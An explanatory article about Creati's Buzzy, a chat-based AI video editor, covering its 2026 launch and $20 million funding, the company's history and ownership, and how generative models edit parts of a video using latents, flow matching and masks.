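# Buzzy, Creati's chat-based AI video editor, and its $20 million funding

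## What is Buzzy, and what did Creati announce in April 2026?

Buzzy is a browser-based video editor that takes requests in ordinary language. The user uploads a clip, types something like "change the background to an office", and gets back an edited version. Creati Gen AI Inc., a startup that issues its announcements from San Francisco, makes Buzzy. Chinese press reports about Buzzy appeared on 24 April 2026, and Creati published an English-language press release, Buzzy (2026), *Buzzy Unveils the World's First AI Video Photoshop*, on 30 April. In it, Creati also announced $20 million in funding led by the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures.

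Creati pitches Buzzy mostly by comparing it to Photoshop, Adobe's program for retouching photographs. A retoucher can use Photoshop to remove a stranger from a holiday photo and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Creati promises that Buzzy can do the same for video without a retoucher.

Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that acted for the investors, confirmed the funding in a short notice, *Redpoint Ventures and CCV Invest in Buzzy's $20 Million Financing*, which gives the same sum and adds Cyber Creation Ventures as an investor. The April evidence about the product comes only from Creati. News sites in Indonesia and Malaysia carried Creati's release, but that isn't independent reporting. The Indonesian site, Tirto, said in a disclaimer that it had no part in preparing the Buzzy text.

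### Timelines, models and chat

Most people who edit video use a timeline editor, a program that lays out clips, sound and effects along a time axis. The user cuts and rearranges clips, adds music and exports the result. These programs work well for arranging footage but are much less help with changing what the camera recorded. To remove a passer-by from a shot by hand, the user has to mark the person in every frame where they appear and fill each gap with plausible background, which can mean editing 240 frames for ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second.

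A generative video model is a neural network (a program that has learned patterns from a large number of examples) that produces video from text, images or other video. The user describes a scene and receives several seconds of footage that nobody filmed. One of the best known is Seedance, from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Version 2.0 accepts text, images, audio and video as input, according to deeplearning.ai's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

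Correcting that footage is the hard part. These models typically start each clip from random noise, so the same request made twice produces two different clips. Someone who repeats a request to fix only the left hand also gets a new face, a new room and a new camera movement.

Buzzy is a chat-based editor, a tool that takes a finished video and a written request and returns an altered video. MyEdit's *Video Edit by Chat* describes a similar product, in which the user asks for a new background, style or product and the AI regenerates the footage. MyEdit says the tool is not for cutting and splicing. Adobe's Firefly service also separates the two kinds of editing. Users make prompt-based edits to a single clip in one place and open a separate editor to add more clips, according to Adobe's *ai video editor*. In September 2026, YouTube also previewed a plain-language editing feature that lets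 people build and refine a project through written guidance, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube previews AI-powered Conversational Editing*.

The April announcement emphasizes local edits, which change one part of a video and should leave everything else as it was. Preservation is the degree to which the rest of the video stays unchanged. It is close to automatic in a timeline editor, because the program has no need to redraw what the user didn't touch. Preservation is harder when an editor regenerates footage, because a presenter's face, the grain of a table and the lettering on a mug may all pass through the model and come out slightly different. These unintended changes can ruin a clip even when a chat-based editor makes the requested change perfectly.

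### The nearly perfect clip

Creati presents Buzzy as a way to save AI-generated videos that are almost right. It argues that creators discard whole videos over one wrong line of dialogue, unwanted object or visual glitch because requesting a new video is easier than fixing the old one, which takes skill and time. Ella Zhang, Buzzy's founder, says in the Buzzy release that she discards 95% of her AI-generated videos every day over "a single small blemish". She proposes generating a video first and refining it afterwards.

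The 95% figure comes from one founder's remark in a sales document and isn't a measurement. It is still worth examining because the value of a tool like this depends heavily on the true figure.

If a fraction *k* of newly generated clips is usable, someone who keeps generating needs 1/*k* attempts, on average, for each good clip. With Zhang's figure of *k* = 0.05, that is twenty attempts. Suppose instead that an editor can repair a flawed clip with probability *r* per try, that each try costs as much as a generation, and that a failed try leaves the original clip intact. A good clip then costs 1 + (1 − *k*)/*r* generations on average. Repair is therefore cheaper whenever an edit is more likely to succeed than a new generation (*r* > *k*).

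By Zhang's figure, that is a very low bar. An editor that succeeded one time in four would reduce the attempts needed from twenty to about five. But if one clip in three were usable to begin with, the same editor would take 3.7 attempts, compared with three without it. The calculation also assumes that each discarded clip has exactly one flaw, which Zhang says is true of hers. Clips with three flaws need three successful edits, and each edit could damage something that was fine. So the pitch is strongest for people whose generated clips fail often but in small ways. As base models (the large generative models on which products like Buzzy run) improve, *k* should rise, and the editor will also have to improve to stay worth using.

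For filmed footage, the argument doesn't depend on the 95% figure, because a reshoot costs money and sometimes the location or the performer is no longer available. Creati says in the release that the tool is worth more to small businesses and marketing teams than to individual creators. In its longest example, which involves filmed footage, a business owner has paid an influencer for a video that sold well. A month later, the owner has a new product in the same series and types a request to replace model A with model B. The influencer's performance stays the same.

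### What users are supposed to be able to ask for

The edits in the release sound like one family. They make quite different demands on the software.

To remove a person from the background, the software has to fill in what was behind them. It can copy this from other frames if the person keeps walking, but has to invent it if they stand still for the whole shot, because the camera never recorded it. It also has to remove their shadow and reflection. Correcting eye contact makes a presenter who was reading notes seem to look into the lens. This changes only a few pixels, but viewers notice a wrong gaze at once, and the correction has to hold through blinks and turns of the head.

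Adjusting the lighting is hardly a local edit, because it changes nearly every pixel. The shape, movement and identity of the things in the picture should stay the same, so comparing pixels before and after would tell us little about whether the edit went well.

Replacing a product in a video is harder when someone is holding it, because their fingers cover part of the object and the covered part changes as the hand turns. If the new bottle is taller or thicker than the old one, the grip should change too, so the promise to keep the influencer's original performance starts to conflict with the promise of a seamless replacement. Creati chose the easier case, a new model of nearly the same shape.

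Creati also gives three sample requests for marketers. One asks for the presenter's script in a different phrasing, which means matching the voice, fitting the lips to the new words, and making room for any extra words. Another asks for a background with "a more high-tech feel", which has no single right answer, so the user will probably need several rounds of edits. The last puts a brand logo in a corner. Any timeline editor can already do that exactly, without risk to the rest of the frame, by laying an image over the video. A generative model that redraws the logo could well do it worse.

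The release's example combines these requests in A/B testing, which means showing different versions of an advertisement to different viewers and keeping the one that sells more. A company shoots one advertisement instead of two and has Buzzy produce ten versions of it. Creati claims that marketers can then find the version with the highest conversion rate (the share of viewers who buy or sign up) in a few minutes rather than several days.

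Producing ten versions quickly is believable. Hugging Face's *Seedance API*, a community-written model card, lists a typical wait of about 300 seconds for a clip from the later Seedance 2.5. Ten clips would therefore take about fifty minutes if made one after another, and less if several ran at once. Finding the best version also requires viewers. To tell a conversion rate of 2% from one of 2.5% by the usual statistical standards, an advertiser needs roughly 14,000 viewers for each version, and more when comparing ten. Buzzy can shorten the time it takes to make the variants, but only an advertiser with a very large audience could test them quickly.

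### "While affecting the rest of the video"

The most important sentence in the announcement contains a mistake. Creati writes that Buzzy makes the changes a user describes "precisely at the pixel level, while affecting the rest of the video", which literally means the opposite of a local edit. "While" must be a mistake for "without", because the passage is about fixing one flaw in an otherwise good clip, and the comparison with Photoshop makes sense only on that reading. The copies of the release in Tirto and the Malaysian newspaper *Kosmo* have the same wording, so the error was almost certainly in Creati's text. Gunderson Dettmer reused most of the sentence in its notice but ended it at "pixel level", before the faulty clause.

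Minor typing error aside, the sentence is a strong technical claim, and Creati offered little to support it. The release points journalists to a press kit with demonstrations and screenshots. It gives no success rate or measurement of how well Buzzy preserves the rest of the footage, and it doesn't explain how Buzzy confines a change to the intended pixels. "Precisely at the pixel level" could mean that the software marks out a region and leaves everything outside it unchanged, or just that the results look clean.

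### An older product with the same name

Before the April launch, a company called Buzzy announced an "AI Viral Machine" on 23 December 2025, the date on TechIntelPro's *Buzzy Launches AI Platform to Generate Viral Content from Trends* (2025). The original announcement, Buzzy's *Buzzy Launches AI Platform Using Social Trend Analysis to Generate Viral Content Ideas*, identifies the chief executive only as "Ella", but its contact address is at buzzy.now, the same domain as the April editor.

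That earlier Buzzy worked in five steps. It analysed a customer's brand and audience, searched social media and competitors' advertisements for trends, and broke successful videos down into parts such as the opening hook and the pacing. It then used those parts to generate a "Full Album" of variations for testing, published them, and used the results to inform the next batch. Creati already had this idea in July 2025, when "Ella" predicted in a company announcement on News Channel Nebraska, *Creati, an AI Viral Ideation Engine, is Leading this High-Potential Sector*, that Creati would become "the ideation engine for everything".

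According to the December text, creators lack ideas, so Buzzy would concentrate on ideas "rather than focusing on production tools or technical execution". Four months later, Buzzy was a production tool, and the problem it addressed was small blemishes in otherwise good clips. A young company is right to change direction if it finds its customers struggling with repairs, but the change makes it harder to treat the April release as the description of a settled product.

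The newer Buzzy keeps parts of the older one. The ten versions of an advertisement are the "Full Album" again, now made by editing one video instead of generating several. The April product also included a bot that infers a user's taste from links the user shares and suggests what to make next. By the summer, a feature of this sort was called Proactive Video Agent. An agent here is a language-model program that plans steps and calls other tools or models to carry out a request. This one searches for ideas, learns what the user likes and helps to recreate videos that have already spread widely, and it goes through more than 50,000 videos a day, according to a review by a rival software maker, Filmora's *Buzzy Now*. An investor's page, *Creati AI*, describes it as a "Proactive Video Agent That Finds Inspiration For You". The feature has little to do with editing, but it shows that Creati has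 in mind users who need a steady supply of short videos in whatever style is currently doing well.

### What a competitor found in June

That review, from June 2026, is the most detailed description of the early product by anyone outside Creati. It may be biased, because Filmora is a competing timeline editor, sold by the software company Wondershare, and the review ends by recommending that Buzzy's customers also use it. Most of the features the review says Buzzy lacks are ones Filmora sells. However, it is easy to check whether a program has a timeline, and a mistake about that would embarrass a competitor.

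Filmora found five groups of tools on the website: a video generator, an image generator, the editing tool, templates and the agent. The video generator ran on other companies' base models, including Seedance 2.0 and Kling. The site had no timeline, trimming, sound mixing, captions or transitions between clips. Exports were limited to 1080p, ordinary high definition, even on the most expensive plan. The site didn't always show the cost of an edit beforehand.

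Buzzy also had no iPhone or Android app, and its site worked poorly on a phone. Zhang had talked about mobile apps, and the investor's page describes the platform as "mobile-first". The most likely source of the confusion is the parent company's other product. App Store's *Creati* lists an iPhone app under Creati's name that makes promotional videos from templates and a product photo. The listing doesn't mention chat-based editing.

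Users of the editing tool could mark an area or type a command. The reviewer picked out four uses: changing the background, adding camera movement, swapping a character and restyling the whole clip, for instance to look like Lego. None of these is the kind of small repair Creati used to introduce the product. Camera movement and restyling change the entire frame by design, so they reveal little about whether Buzzy leaves the rest of the frame unchanged. The reviewer also mentions a local edit, changing the colour of a jacket, and calls doing this without regenerating the clip a real time saver "when it works", but doesn't say how often it works. The review doesn't cover eye contact or removing passers-by, and it includes no test of changing a line of speech.

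According to the plan table in the review, users can't upload human faces on the cheapest paid plan but can on the next one up. Filmora discusses face uploads as a feature for generating new videos with a consistent character. If the same rule applies to footage uploaded for editing, a small business on the cheapest plan couldn't use Buzzy for the influencer job Creati advertised to it.

### From chat box to canvas

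In July Creati changed its description of the product again, in two steps. On 8 July, Buzzy's *Seedance-2-5.ai Launches Seedance 2.5 Model* (2026) announced a newer base model, offering clips of up to 30 seconds in 4K resolution, guided by as many as 50 reference files. Seedance 2.5 is ByteDance's model, though readers could easily think Buzzy built it because the announcement says a Buzzy platform "officially" launched it. Hugging Face's model card describes a closed model that customers access over the internet. Most of its numbers match the announcement, with clips of 4 to 30 seconds and up to 50 reference files (30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio tracks).

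The 4K resolution doesn't match the service documented on the card, which delivers 480p or 720p. A 4K picture has nine times as many pixels as a 720p one. Other suppliers may offer a higher setting, or a separate program may enlarge the picture afterwards, but Creati's announcement doesn't explain the difference. This matters to customers because enlargement makes an image sharper without recovering detail that the model never produced.

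On 22 July Creati relaunched Buzzy on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new software and visitors vote and comment. The new slogan was "Your creative AI co-director", and the founder's text on hunted.space's *Buzzy* now described the product as "the first truly agentic infinite canvas for video creation". An infinite canvas is a workspace without edges where the user spreads out and connects images, clips and notes. The newsletter Tech Landscape calls the infinite canvas the popular interface for people who want finer control than a conversational assistant gives, and lists canvases from the video companies LTX Studio, Higgsfield and Kaiber.

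That description fits Buzzy awkwardly, because its whole appeal in April was that a conversation would be enough. The move to a canvas suggests that it wasn't enough for larger projects, or at least that Creati's customers wanted somewhere to keep their material. An October article in the Chinese industry column 数智奔流 (2026), *夹在字节缝隙中的AI融资明星们* ("the AI funding stars caught in ByteDance's gaps"), gives the commercial reason for such platforms: creators were moving files between models, asset libraries, storyboard tools and editing software, and a single workspace saves them the exporting.

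Creati's ambitions had also grown. Zhang wrote about more than 70 image and video models, more than 50 tools, and films or studio-quality advertisements lasting 20 minutes, instead of 15-second clips. Zhang still listed precise editing "like photoshop", but as one of several features.

If the longest clip Seedance 2.5 makes in one pass is 30 seconds, a 20-minute film consists of at least forty clips joined together. "Unlimited length", another phrase from the relaunch, therefore refers to how many clips a user can join. It is harder to keep a character's face, clothes and voice the same in all of them, particularly when different models made different shots. Several commenters asked about this. One of them, on Product Hunt's *Buzzy*, had tried the editor and reported that the main character stayed surprisingly consistent over long scenes.

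Editing had a much tighter limit. A user who wanted to turn a longer video into short advertisements wrote that the AI Edit feature accepted uploads of no more than 14 seconds. The comment appears on a second hunted.space page for Buzzy, which has the same text by Zhang but different comments. This is a single report, and Creati may have raised the limit since. If the report was accurate, the limit seriously undercuts the April promise that users could "modify any video". A user would have to split a one-minute advertisement into five pieces and a 20-minute film into 86. The replacement product might then look different from one piece to the next, which would bring the consistency problem into footage that was consistent before the edit.

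Other comments deal with everyday use. On Product Hunt, one person asked for a simple timeline view because it was hard to see where scenes began and ended. Another wanted a version history because bad edits were difficult to undo cleanly. The second complaint matters because the case for repairing clips instead of regenerating them depends on a failed repair wasting only one attempt. If the earlier version is hard to recover, the user could lose the clip as well.

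Launch-day comments are weak evidence in either direction, because Zhang was offering the Product Hunt community a discount, many commenters hadn't yet used the product, and congratulations are customary there. A few commenters do address Buzzy's central promise. One user wrote on hunted.space that making edits with a single spoken sentence had saved countless hours of reshooting. Another, on the second page, called the overall experience great but found that complex scenes "can still have some small details that need fixing", which is the kind of problem Buzzy was launched to solve. A third, who edits many short videos, possibly for a living, asked about the claim "photoshop your video in one click": "does the rest of the frame stay put?" Someone else asked whether Buzzy changes only a masked region (pixels marked out in advance) or regenerates the affected frames. The comments reproduced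 on the page include no answer from Creati to either question.

In August, a Product Hunt thread promoting Buzzy's Seedance 2.5 page included advice to make several versions of the same concept and change one element of the prompt at a time, such as the lighting or camera distance, to learn which instructions shape the result. This is sensible advice for anyone using a generative video model, but it is also much like the routine Zhang had complained about in April, when she said that creators were stuck writing prompt after prompt and needed a way to fix the clip they already had.

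## Who is behind Buzzy, and who paid for it?

Buzzy is the third main product from Ella Zhang's company. The first, ZMO.ai, made pictures of clothes for online shops, and the second, the Creati app, made advertising videos. All three are marketed as a way for sellers to avoid paying for another shoot. Zhang's view of which part of the work customers will pay for has changed.

### ZMO.ai and the virtual fashion model

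Online clothes shops usually want a photograph of each garment on a person. ZMO.ai's software made pictures of real garments on invented people. Merchants chose the model's face, height, skin tone, body shape and pose, according to fashionabc's *ZMO.AI*. The software used generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other. One generates pictures, and the other distinguishes them from real photographs. As the second network gets better at detecting fakes, training pushes the first to make more convincing ones.

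Zhang launched the product on Product Hunt, under the name Ella Freya, as a quicker and cheaper replacement for photo shoots. By May 2022 she was making a more ambitious argument. She told Pandaily, in *AI Startup ZMO.ai Secures $8M in Round-A Financing*, that a garment takes two or three months to get from design to shop, but that a seller with virtual models could put it online first and start manufacturing only once orders came in. Zhang was also discussing a partnership with Shein, a fast-fashion retailer that was adding 2,000 to 3,000 products a day.

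Reports from that month disagree about the savings. Pandaily reported an 80% cut in the cost of putting a product on the shelf, while Qian (2022), in *AI Content Generator ZMO.AI Raises USD 8Mn in Series A Round*, reported a cut of up to 20%. One of them probably confused cutting costs *by* 80% with cutting them *to* 20%. The estimate was the company's own, for a product that Qian described as still in closed, invitation-only beta.

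ZMO.ai later drew 7 million monthly users, few of whom paid, according to *The Imperfect AI That Helped Creati Hit $10 Million ARR*, AIM Research's 2025 interview with Zhang. By then it seems to have been a rather different product. AIM Research calls it a text-to-image tool, which makes pictures from typed descriptions. That would explain both the lack of revenue and the large audience, which would be surprising for a service that makes catalogue photos. It would also explain why Zhang says "we didn't understand why people were using it, or what problem it solved", because a clothes shop's reason for using the service would have been clear.

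### Creati, from selfies to synthetic presenters

Zhang says she then applied a lesson from Apple, talking to users in person instead of relying on surveys. She and her team spoke to more than 300 users and concluded that marketers would pay for finished videos that showed their own products and didn't require learning to write prompts.

The Creati app came out in March 2024, according to App Store data, and its copyright notice dates from 2023. Its App Store description suggests a less direct route from the interviews to the product. The description opens with putting a shoe or a hamburger into a video template, but most of it is about selfies. Users can fix a "weird face", make a yearbook portrait or a better dating-profile picture, or place themselves in Antarctica. Creati probably began as a consumer photo app and later became a marketing tool but kept the old sales text.

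The marketing version was a marketplace where influencers made video templates and small businesses uploaded product photos to get their own versions. Influencers earned money when businesses used their templates, which gave them a reason to promote the app, according to Creati's 2025 promotional article on News Channel Nebraska. The difficult step was putting the product into the video without changing the product's appearance. Creati said it had developed its own model for this, trained on proprietary industry data. Buzzy's product-replacement example from April 2026 is much the same task applied to footage the customer already has.

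Creati then added AI Ambassadors, synthetic presenters for advertisements. According to VentureBeat, a brand uploads clothing, accessories and product details and pairs them with a presenter that imitates human movement and emotion. The software also writes the script and records the voice. Zhang told AIM Research that making the face, body and voice express the same thing was harder than matching the lips to the words. A presenter who looks surprised without moving their cheeks, she said, "breaks the illusion". Her team spent more than six months on a specialised encoder (the part of a neural network that turns its input into numbers the rest can use) and cloned the vocal styles of over 20 influencers.

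ZMO.ai had planned something similar before the ambassadors. Pandaily reported that in 2022 the company was planning to have GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, write speeches for its virtual models.

### Three diagnoses in about a year

The AIM Research interview describes video production as the bottleneck for brands with thousands of products. In the News Channel Nebraska article from the same year, Zhang says the opposite. She noticed that leading video-generation startups, which could presumably make all the footage they wanted, still paid agencies $70,000 to $100,000 for a launch video. The agencies told her that most of the money went to ideas, storylines and hooks.

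This was the thinking behind the first version of Buzzy, the "AI Viral Machine" of December 2025. It was still the pitch on 20 February 2026, when Blockchain.News' *Buzzy vs Seedance 2.0* (2026) summarised a post on X by Huang Song. Huang recommended Buzzy over Seedance 2.0 because it learned the structure of successful videos instead of cloning them. Ten weeks later, Zhang identified the problem as small blemishes. By June, Buzzy's own video generator ran partly on Seedance 2.0.

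Zhang presents each diagnosis as what customers really need, and the last two are less than a year apart. Her only published evidence for the latest one is her own 95% figure and a remark that users struggle with details. A generous reading is that her diagnosis changed because the market did. Good ideas became scarce as base models made footage cheap to produce, and the ability to fix clips became scarce once many people were generating them. The interviews with 300 users also show more care than many startups take.

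### The founder and her colleagues

Zhang's Chinese name is Zhang Shiying (张诗莹). According to Pandaily, she was a core member of the founding team for AirPods, Apple's wireless earphones, and then became a systems architect at Google for augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on the user's view of the real world. Her projects there included Google's smart glasses, Glass. She also worked at Oculus VR, which made virtual-reality headsets, according to De la Maza in *AI Video Editor Buzzy Raises $20M for Advanced Editing Tools*.

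Accounts from 2022 and 2026 consistently mention Apple and Google, although the details probably all come from Zhang or her company. The order of events is less clear. In the AIM Research interview, Zhang talks about leaving Apple to work on something she cared about, and Google doesn't come up.

Zhang has a strong background in consumer hardware, but not in generative video. She has said, "I wasn't an expert in AI. But I believed I could learn." Much of ZMO.ai's AI expertise came from her co-founders. fashionabc lists Liqian Ma, who has a doctorate in computer vision from KU Leuven in Belgium, and Yang Han, who had worked on AI styling at companies such as Tencent and SenseTime. A third co-founder, Minzhe Yin, knew e-commerce and cross-border trade. Neither Creati's announcement of the 2026 funding nor the law firm's notices about it mention any of the three, so it is unclear whether they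 still work at the company.

### One business, several names

Creati Gen AI Inc. launched Buzzy, but the investors' lawyers, Gunderson Dettmer, name Buzzy's parent company as 感知阶跃 (Ganzhi Jieyue, roughly "Perceptual Leap") in a Chinese-language notice, *高锐助力投资人完成「Buzzy」2000万美元融资* ("Gunderson helps investors complete Buzzy's $20 million financing"). The App Store lists IMGCreator Limited as the seller of the Creati app and "GanZhiJieYue Inc.", the same Chinese name in Latin letters, as the copyright holder. Zhang's contact address in Buzzy's April 2026 release still ends in zmo.ai.

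These clues show that the products belong to one business, but not which company owns which. The legal structure matters to investors, who buy shares in a particular company, and to customers, who sign contracts with one. Creati says in its release that it raised the money. The law firm's English notice calls it a financing of Buzzy, and de la Maza attributes it to "Perception Leap".

Pandaily and Qian say that ZMO.ai started in 2020, while Gunderson Dettmer dates the parent company to 2021. Founders often work together for some months before they register a company, which could explain the difference. A later parent company could also have taken over an existing business.

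Creati's location is harder to establish. In 2022, Qian placed its headquarters in Hangzhou, China. The 2026 press release has a San Francisco dateline, but that is little evidence of where Creati's staff work. De la Maza lists the company under the United States. The lawyers who handled the 2026 investment work in Beijing, but they represented the investors and could have done so wherever Creati's offices were. The safest description is that Creati has Chinese roots and a Chinese parent, and presents itself to English-speaking customers as a San Francisco startup.

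### The money

ZMO.ai raised $8 million in May 2022. The investment firm Hillhouse Capital led the round, and GGV Capital and GSR Ventures also invested. Pandaily reported that GGV and GSR had been the company's angel investors, or earliest backers, but did not say how much they had invested then.

The 2026 round, from Redpoint Ventures, Cyber Creation Ventures and possibly others, may have raised slightly more than the announced $20 million. Gunderson Dettmer's Chinese notice gives the amount as "over $20 million" in the text but $20 million in the headline, which looks like rounding. According to de la Maza, Deep Ventures was the exclusive financial adviser. The two rounds total at least $28 million, plus whatever the angel investors paid.

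There may have been other investors in 2026. In its Chinese notice, Gunderson Dettmer calls its two clients "important investors" in the round, which doesn't rule out others. One possible investor is the Alibaba Hong Kong Entrepreneurs Fund, which Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce company, launched in 2015. The fund's page on Buzzy, *Creati AI*, records an investment in 2026.

Alibaba Entrepreneurs Fund's *Empowering Startups* describes the fund's three pools of money. One is for startups based in Hong Kong or with founders from there. Another covers the Greater Bay Area, the region around Hong Kong, Macau and Guangdong, which doesn't include Hangzhou. The third is the $150 million NextGen Fund for companies that use AI. NextGen Partners, a firm founded by former Alibaba staff, manages it. The NextGen Fund has a global mandate and is meant to help AI startups from mainland China expand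 overseas, according to its launch announcement, Alibaba Entrepreneurs Fund (2024). Buzzy fits that description best, though the portfolio page doesn't specify which pool invested.

It is unclear whether Alibaba's fund joined the Redpoint round. The year matches, and a company that closes a $20 million round often takes money from several investors. But neither Creati nor the law firm names the fund, and it could have made a separate investment earlier or later in 2026. The investment may also have been small. Between 2015 and December 2024, the Alibaba Entrepreneurs Fund put just over $100 million into more than 80 startups, or about $1.25 million each, although the newer NextGen Fund could afford larger investments.

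Even a small investment could be useful to Buzzy, because the fund offers its companies business opportunities across Alibaba's network, where many merchants need product videos. Alibaba has its own reasons for offering these opportunities. Cendrowski (2015) reported that when Alibaba announced its first startup funds for Hong Kong and Taiwan, it said it was looking for entrepreneurs who wanted to use its e-commerce, logistics, cloud and financial services.

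### Series A, B or C?

Startups usually label their investment rounds by letter. Series A is typically the first large round after the angel or "seed" money, and B and C follow as the company grows. The letters have no fixed legal meaning, but they roughly indicate how many times a company has sold shares and how mature it is.

Both 2022 reports call the $8 million a Series A, which would make the 2026 round a Series B. But the Alibaba fund's page lists Buzzy at Series A, and de la Maza calls the $20 million a Series C.

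The Series C label has the weakest support. It appears without explanation in a line of summary data on a website that compiles funding news. It would imply another round between 2022 and 2026 that Creati didn't mention in its release, which is possible because startups sometimes raise money without announcing it. The Alibaba fund is better placed to know because it owns part of the company. However, its label is listed under "current fundraising stage" and may describe the size of the business or a separate investment. The fund's label could also be correct for the Redpoint round if the company restarted its lettering after changing from ZMO.ai to Creati.

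Creati and the law firm Gunderson Dettmer know which series the round was, but neither gives it a letter. This isn't suspicious in itself, since the firm's list of recent deals labels several as Series A or C and describes several others only as a "financing". Series B is a reasonable guess if a label is needed, but "the 2026 round" is more accurate.

### What Creati hasn't disclosed

The largest gap in the public information is Creati's valuation, the price that investors put on the whole company. If $20 million bought 10% of Creati, the company was worth $200 million after the investment, but if it bought 25%, the company was worth only $80 million. Creati hasn't published the share investors received either, so we can't tell from the funding alone whether they saw Buzzy as a likely success or as a cheap bet.

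Creati also hasn't said how much each investor paid, whether the money arrived all at once, or whether Redpoint got a board seat. It hasn't disclosed who gets paid first if the company is sold, but startups rarely publish such terms. They can matter as much as the valuation. Investors commonly have the right to take their money back before the founders and staff receive anything, so if Creati sold for $30 million, the first $20 million could go to the 2026 investors.

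Creati says in its release that the money will support Buzzy's launch and further development. Gunderson Dettmer, writing in Chinese, lists research on the underlying technology, improvements to the core product and expansion into global markets. Neither gives a breakdown. The research matters most to Buzzy's customers because the video generator runs on other companies' base models. It could mean training a model of Creati's own, as the company says it did for product consistency in 2025, or building better software around the models it rents. Training its own model would make Buzzy less dependent on suppliers such as ByteDance, but would use up the $20 million much faster.

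## How does software change one part of a video and keep the rest?

Creati hasn't published how Buzzy edits a video, but researchers have described several methods in detail. They differ mainly in whether the software copies the pixels the user didn't ask to change or redraws them to match the original. Copying is safer, but it only works when the rest of the picture should stay the same, and several of the edits Creati advertises affect more of the picture than they seem to.

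### Compressing the video

Ten seconds of 1080p video at 24 frames a second contains 240 frames. Each frame is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so the clip has about 498 million pixels. Every pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which makes about 1.5 billion numbers. Working on these directly would take far too much computing, so most generative video models work on latents, a compressed numerical form of the video. One neural network, the encoder, turns pixels into latents, and another, the decoder, turns latents back into pixels.

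The encoder in *VINCIE-NExT* (2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore, ByteDance and the University of Science and Technology of China, shrinks a video's width and height by a factor of eight each, and time by a factor of four. A clip of *T* frames becomes 1 + (*T* − 1)/4 latent frames, because the first frame has its own latent frame and each later group of four shares one.

The formula works only when *T* is one more than a multiple of four. If the software repeats one frame of the ten-second clip to make 241, it gets 61 latent frames of 240 × 135 positions each, or 1,976,400 positions in total. The clip has about 250 times as many pixels. Each position holds several numbers, called channels. With 16 channels, a common choice, the latent has about 32 million numbers, or one for every 47 in the original.

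This much compression loses information. The encoder learns to keep what matters most to the look of the picture, and the decoder fills in the rest with plausible detail. Small lettering, fabric weave and film grain are most likely to degrade. A clip that passes through both therefore comes out slightly different even if nobody asks for an edit.

Latents are also coarse. Each position covers a block of 8 × 8 pixels in four successive frames, or 256 pixels. The decoder also mixes in information from neighbouring positions, so changing one position can alter pixels well outside its own block. Creati's phrase "precisely at the pixel level" is therefore hard to take literally when a model edits latents. An exact boundary requires an extra step after decoding.

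### Turning noise into an edited video

Once the software has the latents, a model has to produce new ones that include the edit. *Aurora* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an experimental editor of the same name does this. The editor builds on Wan2.2, an openly available base model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns).

Each training example includes a source video, an instruction and a finished edit. The training program encodes the finished edit as latents and mixes them with random noise. The network sees the mixture, along with the source and the instruction, and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the finished edit. Researchers call this flow matching. The mixture and the training objective are:

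zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

L(θ) = E ‖ v(zₜ, t, x; θ) − (z₁ − z₀) ‖²

- z₁ is the finished edit, as latents.
- z₀ is random noise of the same size, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- t is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the position on the straight line from noise (0) to finished edit (1), and zₜ is the mixture at that point.
- x stands for the conditions: the instruction, the source video and any reference images.
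- θ stands for the network's parameters, and v is the velocity it predicts, meaning the direction and size of the change from noise to edit.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared errors over every number in the latent.
- E is the average over training examples, noise samples and values of t.
- L is the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible.

When a customer asks for an edit, the software starts from pure noise because no finished version exists yet. It gets a velocity from the network, moves the latents a small step in that direction and repeats. Aurora takes 50 steps, then the decoder turns the result into frames.

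Suppose a latent number that helps describe a patch of wall behind a presenter should be 0.6, and the noise starts it at −1. The correct velocity is 1.6, and fifty steps of 1.6/50 take the number from −1 to 0.6. If the network predicts 1.4 throughout, the number ends at 0.4, and the wall comes out a slightly different shade even though the user didn't ask to change it.

Aurora reduces this kind of error by giving the network the source video's latents alongside the noisy ones. The noisy latents change at every step, but the source latents stay clean and fixed, so the network can always refer to the original. The training objective also encourages copying. If an edit changes a mug that fills 2% of the frame, most of the loss comes from the other 98%, where the correct output usually matches the source. But the network only learns to approximate the source, and no step restores the original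 pixels outside the edit.

The network also learns any flaws in its examples. It is hard to film the same ten seconds twice with only the mug changed, so researchers often use other AI tools to make the edited version. *VINCIE-NExT* warns that errors compound when several such tools work in sequence. If the background drifts slightly in the training pairs, the network learns to produce small drifts too. Still images are easier to pair and make up slightly more than half of Aurora's 4.7 million training pairs.

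Using the source video as a condition takes a lot of computation. The network groups latent positions into units called tokens, and its attention mechanism compares every token with every other. If each token covers a two-by-two patch of positions, the ten-second example comes to about half a million tokens. Adding the source doubles that and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, which helps explain why editing services limit the length of uploads. In its high-resolution training stage, Aurora used clips of 81 frames, or about 3.4 seconds at 24 frames a second. Each frame had 921,600 pixels, the size of a 720p picture.

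### Copying the pixels outside a mask

Some edits, such as cropping a video or adding a logo, need none of this. Ordinary software crops a video by discarding the edges and adds a logo by replacing the pixels in one corner. Everything else stays identical until the program saves the file. Common video formats lose some detail each time a program re-encodes the picture, so even a cropped clip usually differs a little from the original, but this loss doesn't give a person a slightly different face.

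A generative editor can get nearly the same guarantee with a mask, which marks the pixels in each frame that the edit may change. A model generates new content for the marked area, and the software combines it with the original, pixel by pixel:

output = mask × new + (1 − mask) × source

The mask is 1 where the edit applies and 0 everywhere else. Where it is 0, the formula returns the source pixel exactly, however poor the model's output is. Near the edge of the edit, editors often use values between 0 and 1 to hide the join. If a source pixel has a brightness of 100, the new one has 140 and the mask is 0.25, the output is 110. A logo overlay uses the same formula, but the software has the correct mask and the new pixels in advance.

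This guarantee holds only if the software blends after decoding. It can also blend latents, which often hides the join better because the decoder then smooths the two parts together. But the whole picture, including the parts outside the mask, then passes through the decoder and picks up the compression losses described above. A company using either method could truthfully say that it uses masks.

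The mask also has to cover everything the edit should affect. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the instruction to remove a hand holding a yellow rose has to add that the shadow on the wall should go too. If the mask covered only the hand and rose, the blending formula would leave the shadow unchanged after the hand was gone. Reflections cause the same problem, and they can be further from the object. For example, a passer-by may be reflected in a shop window on the other side of the frame.

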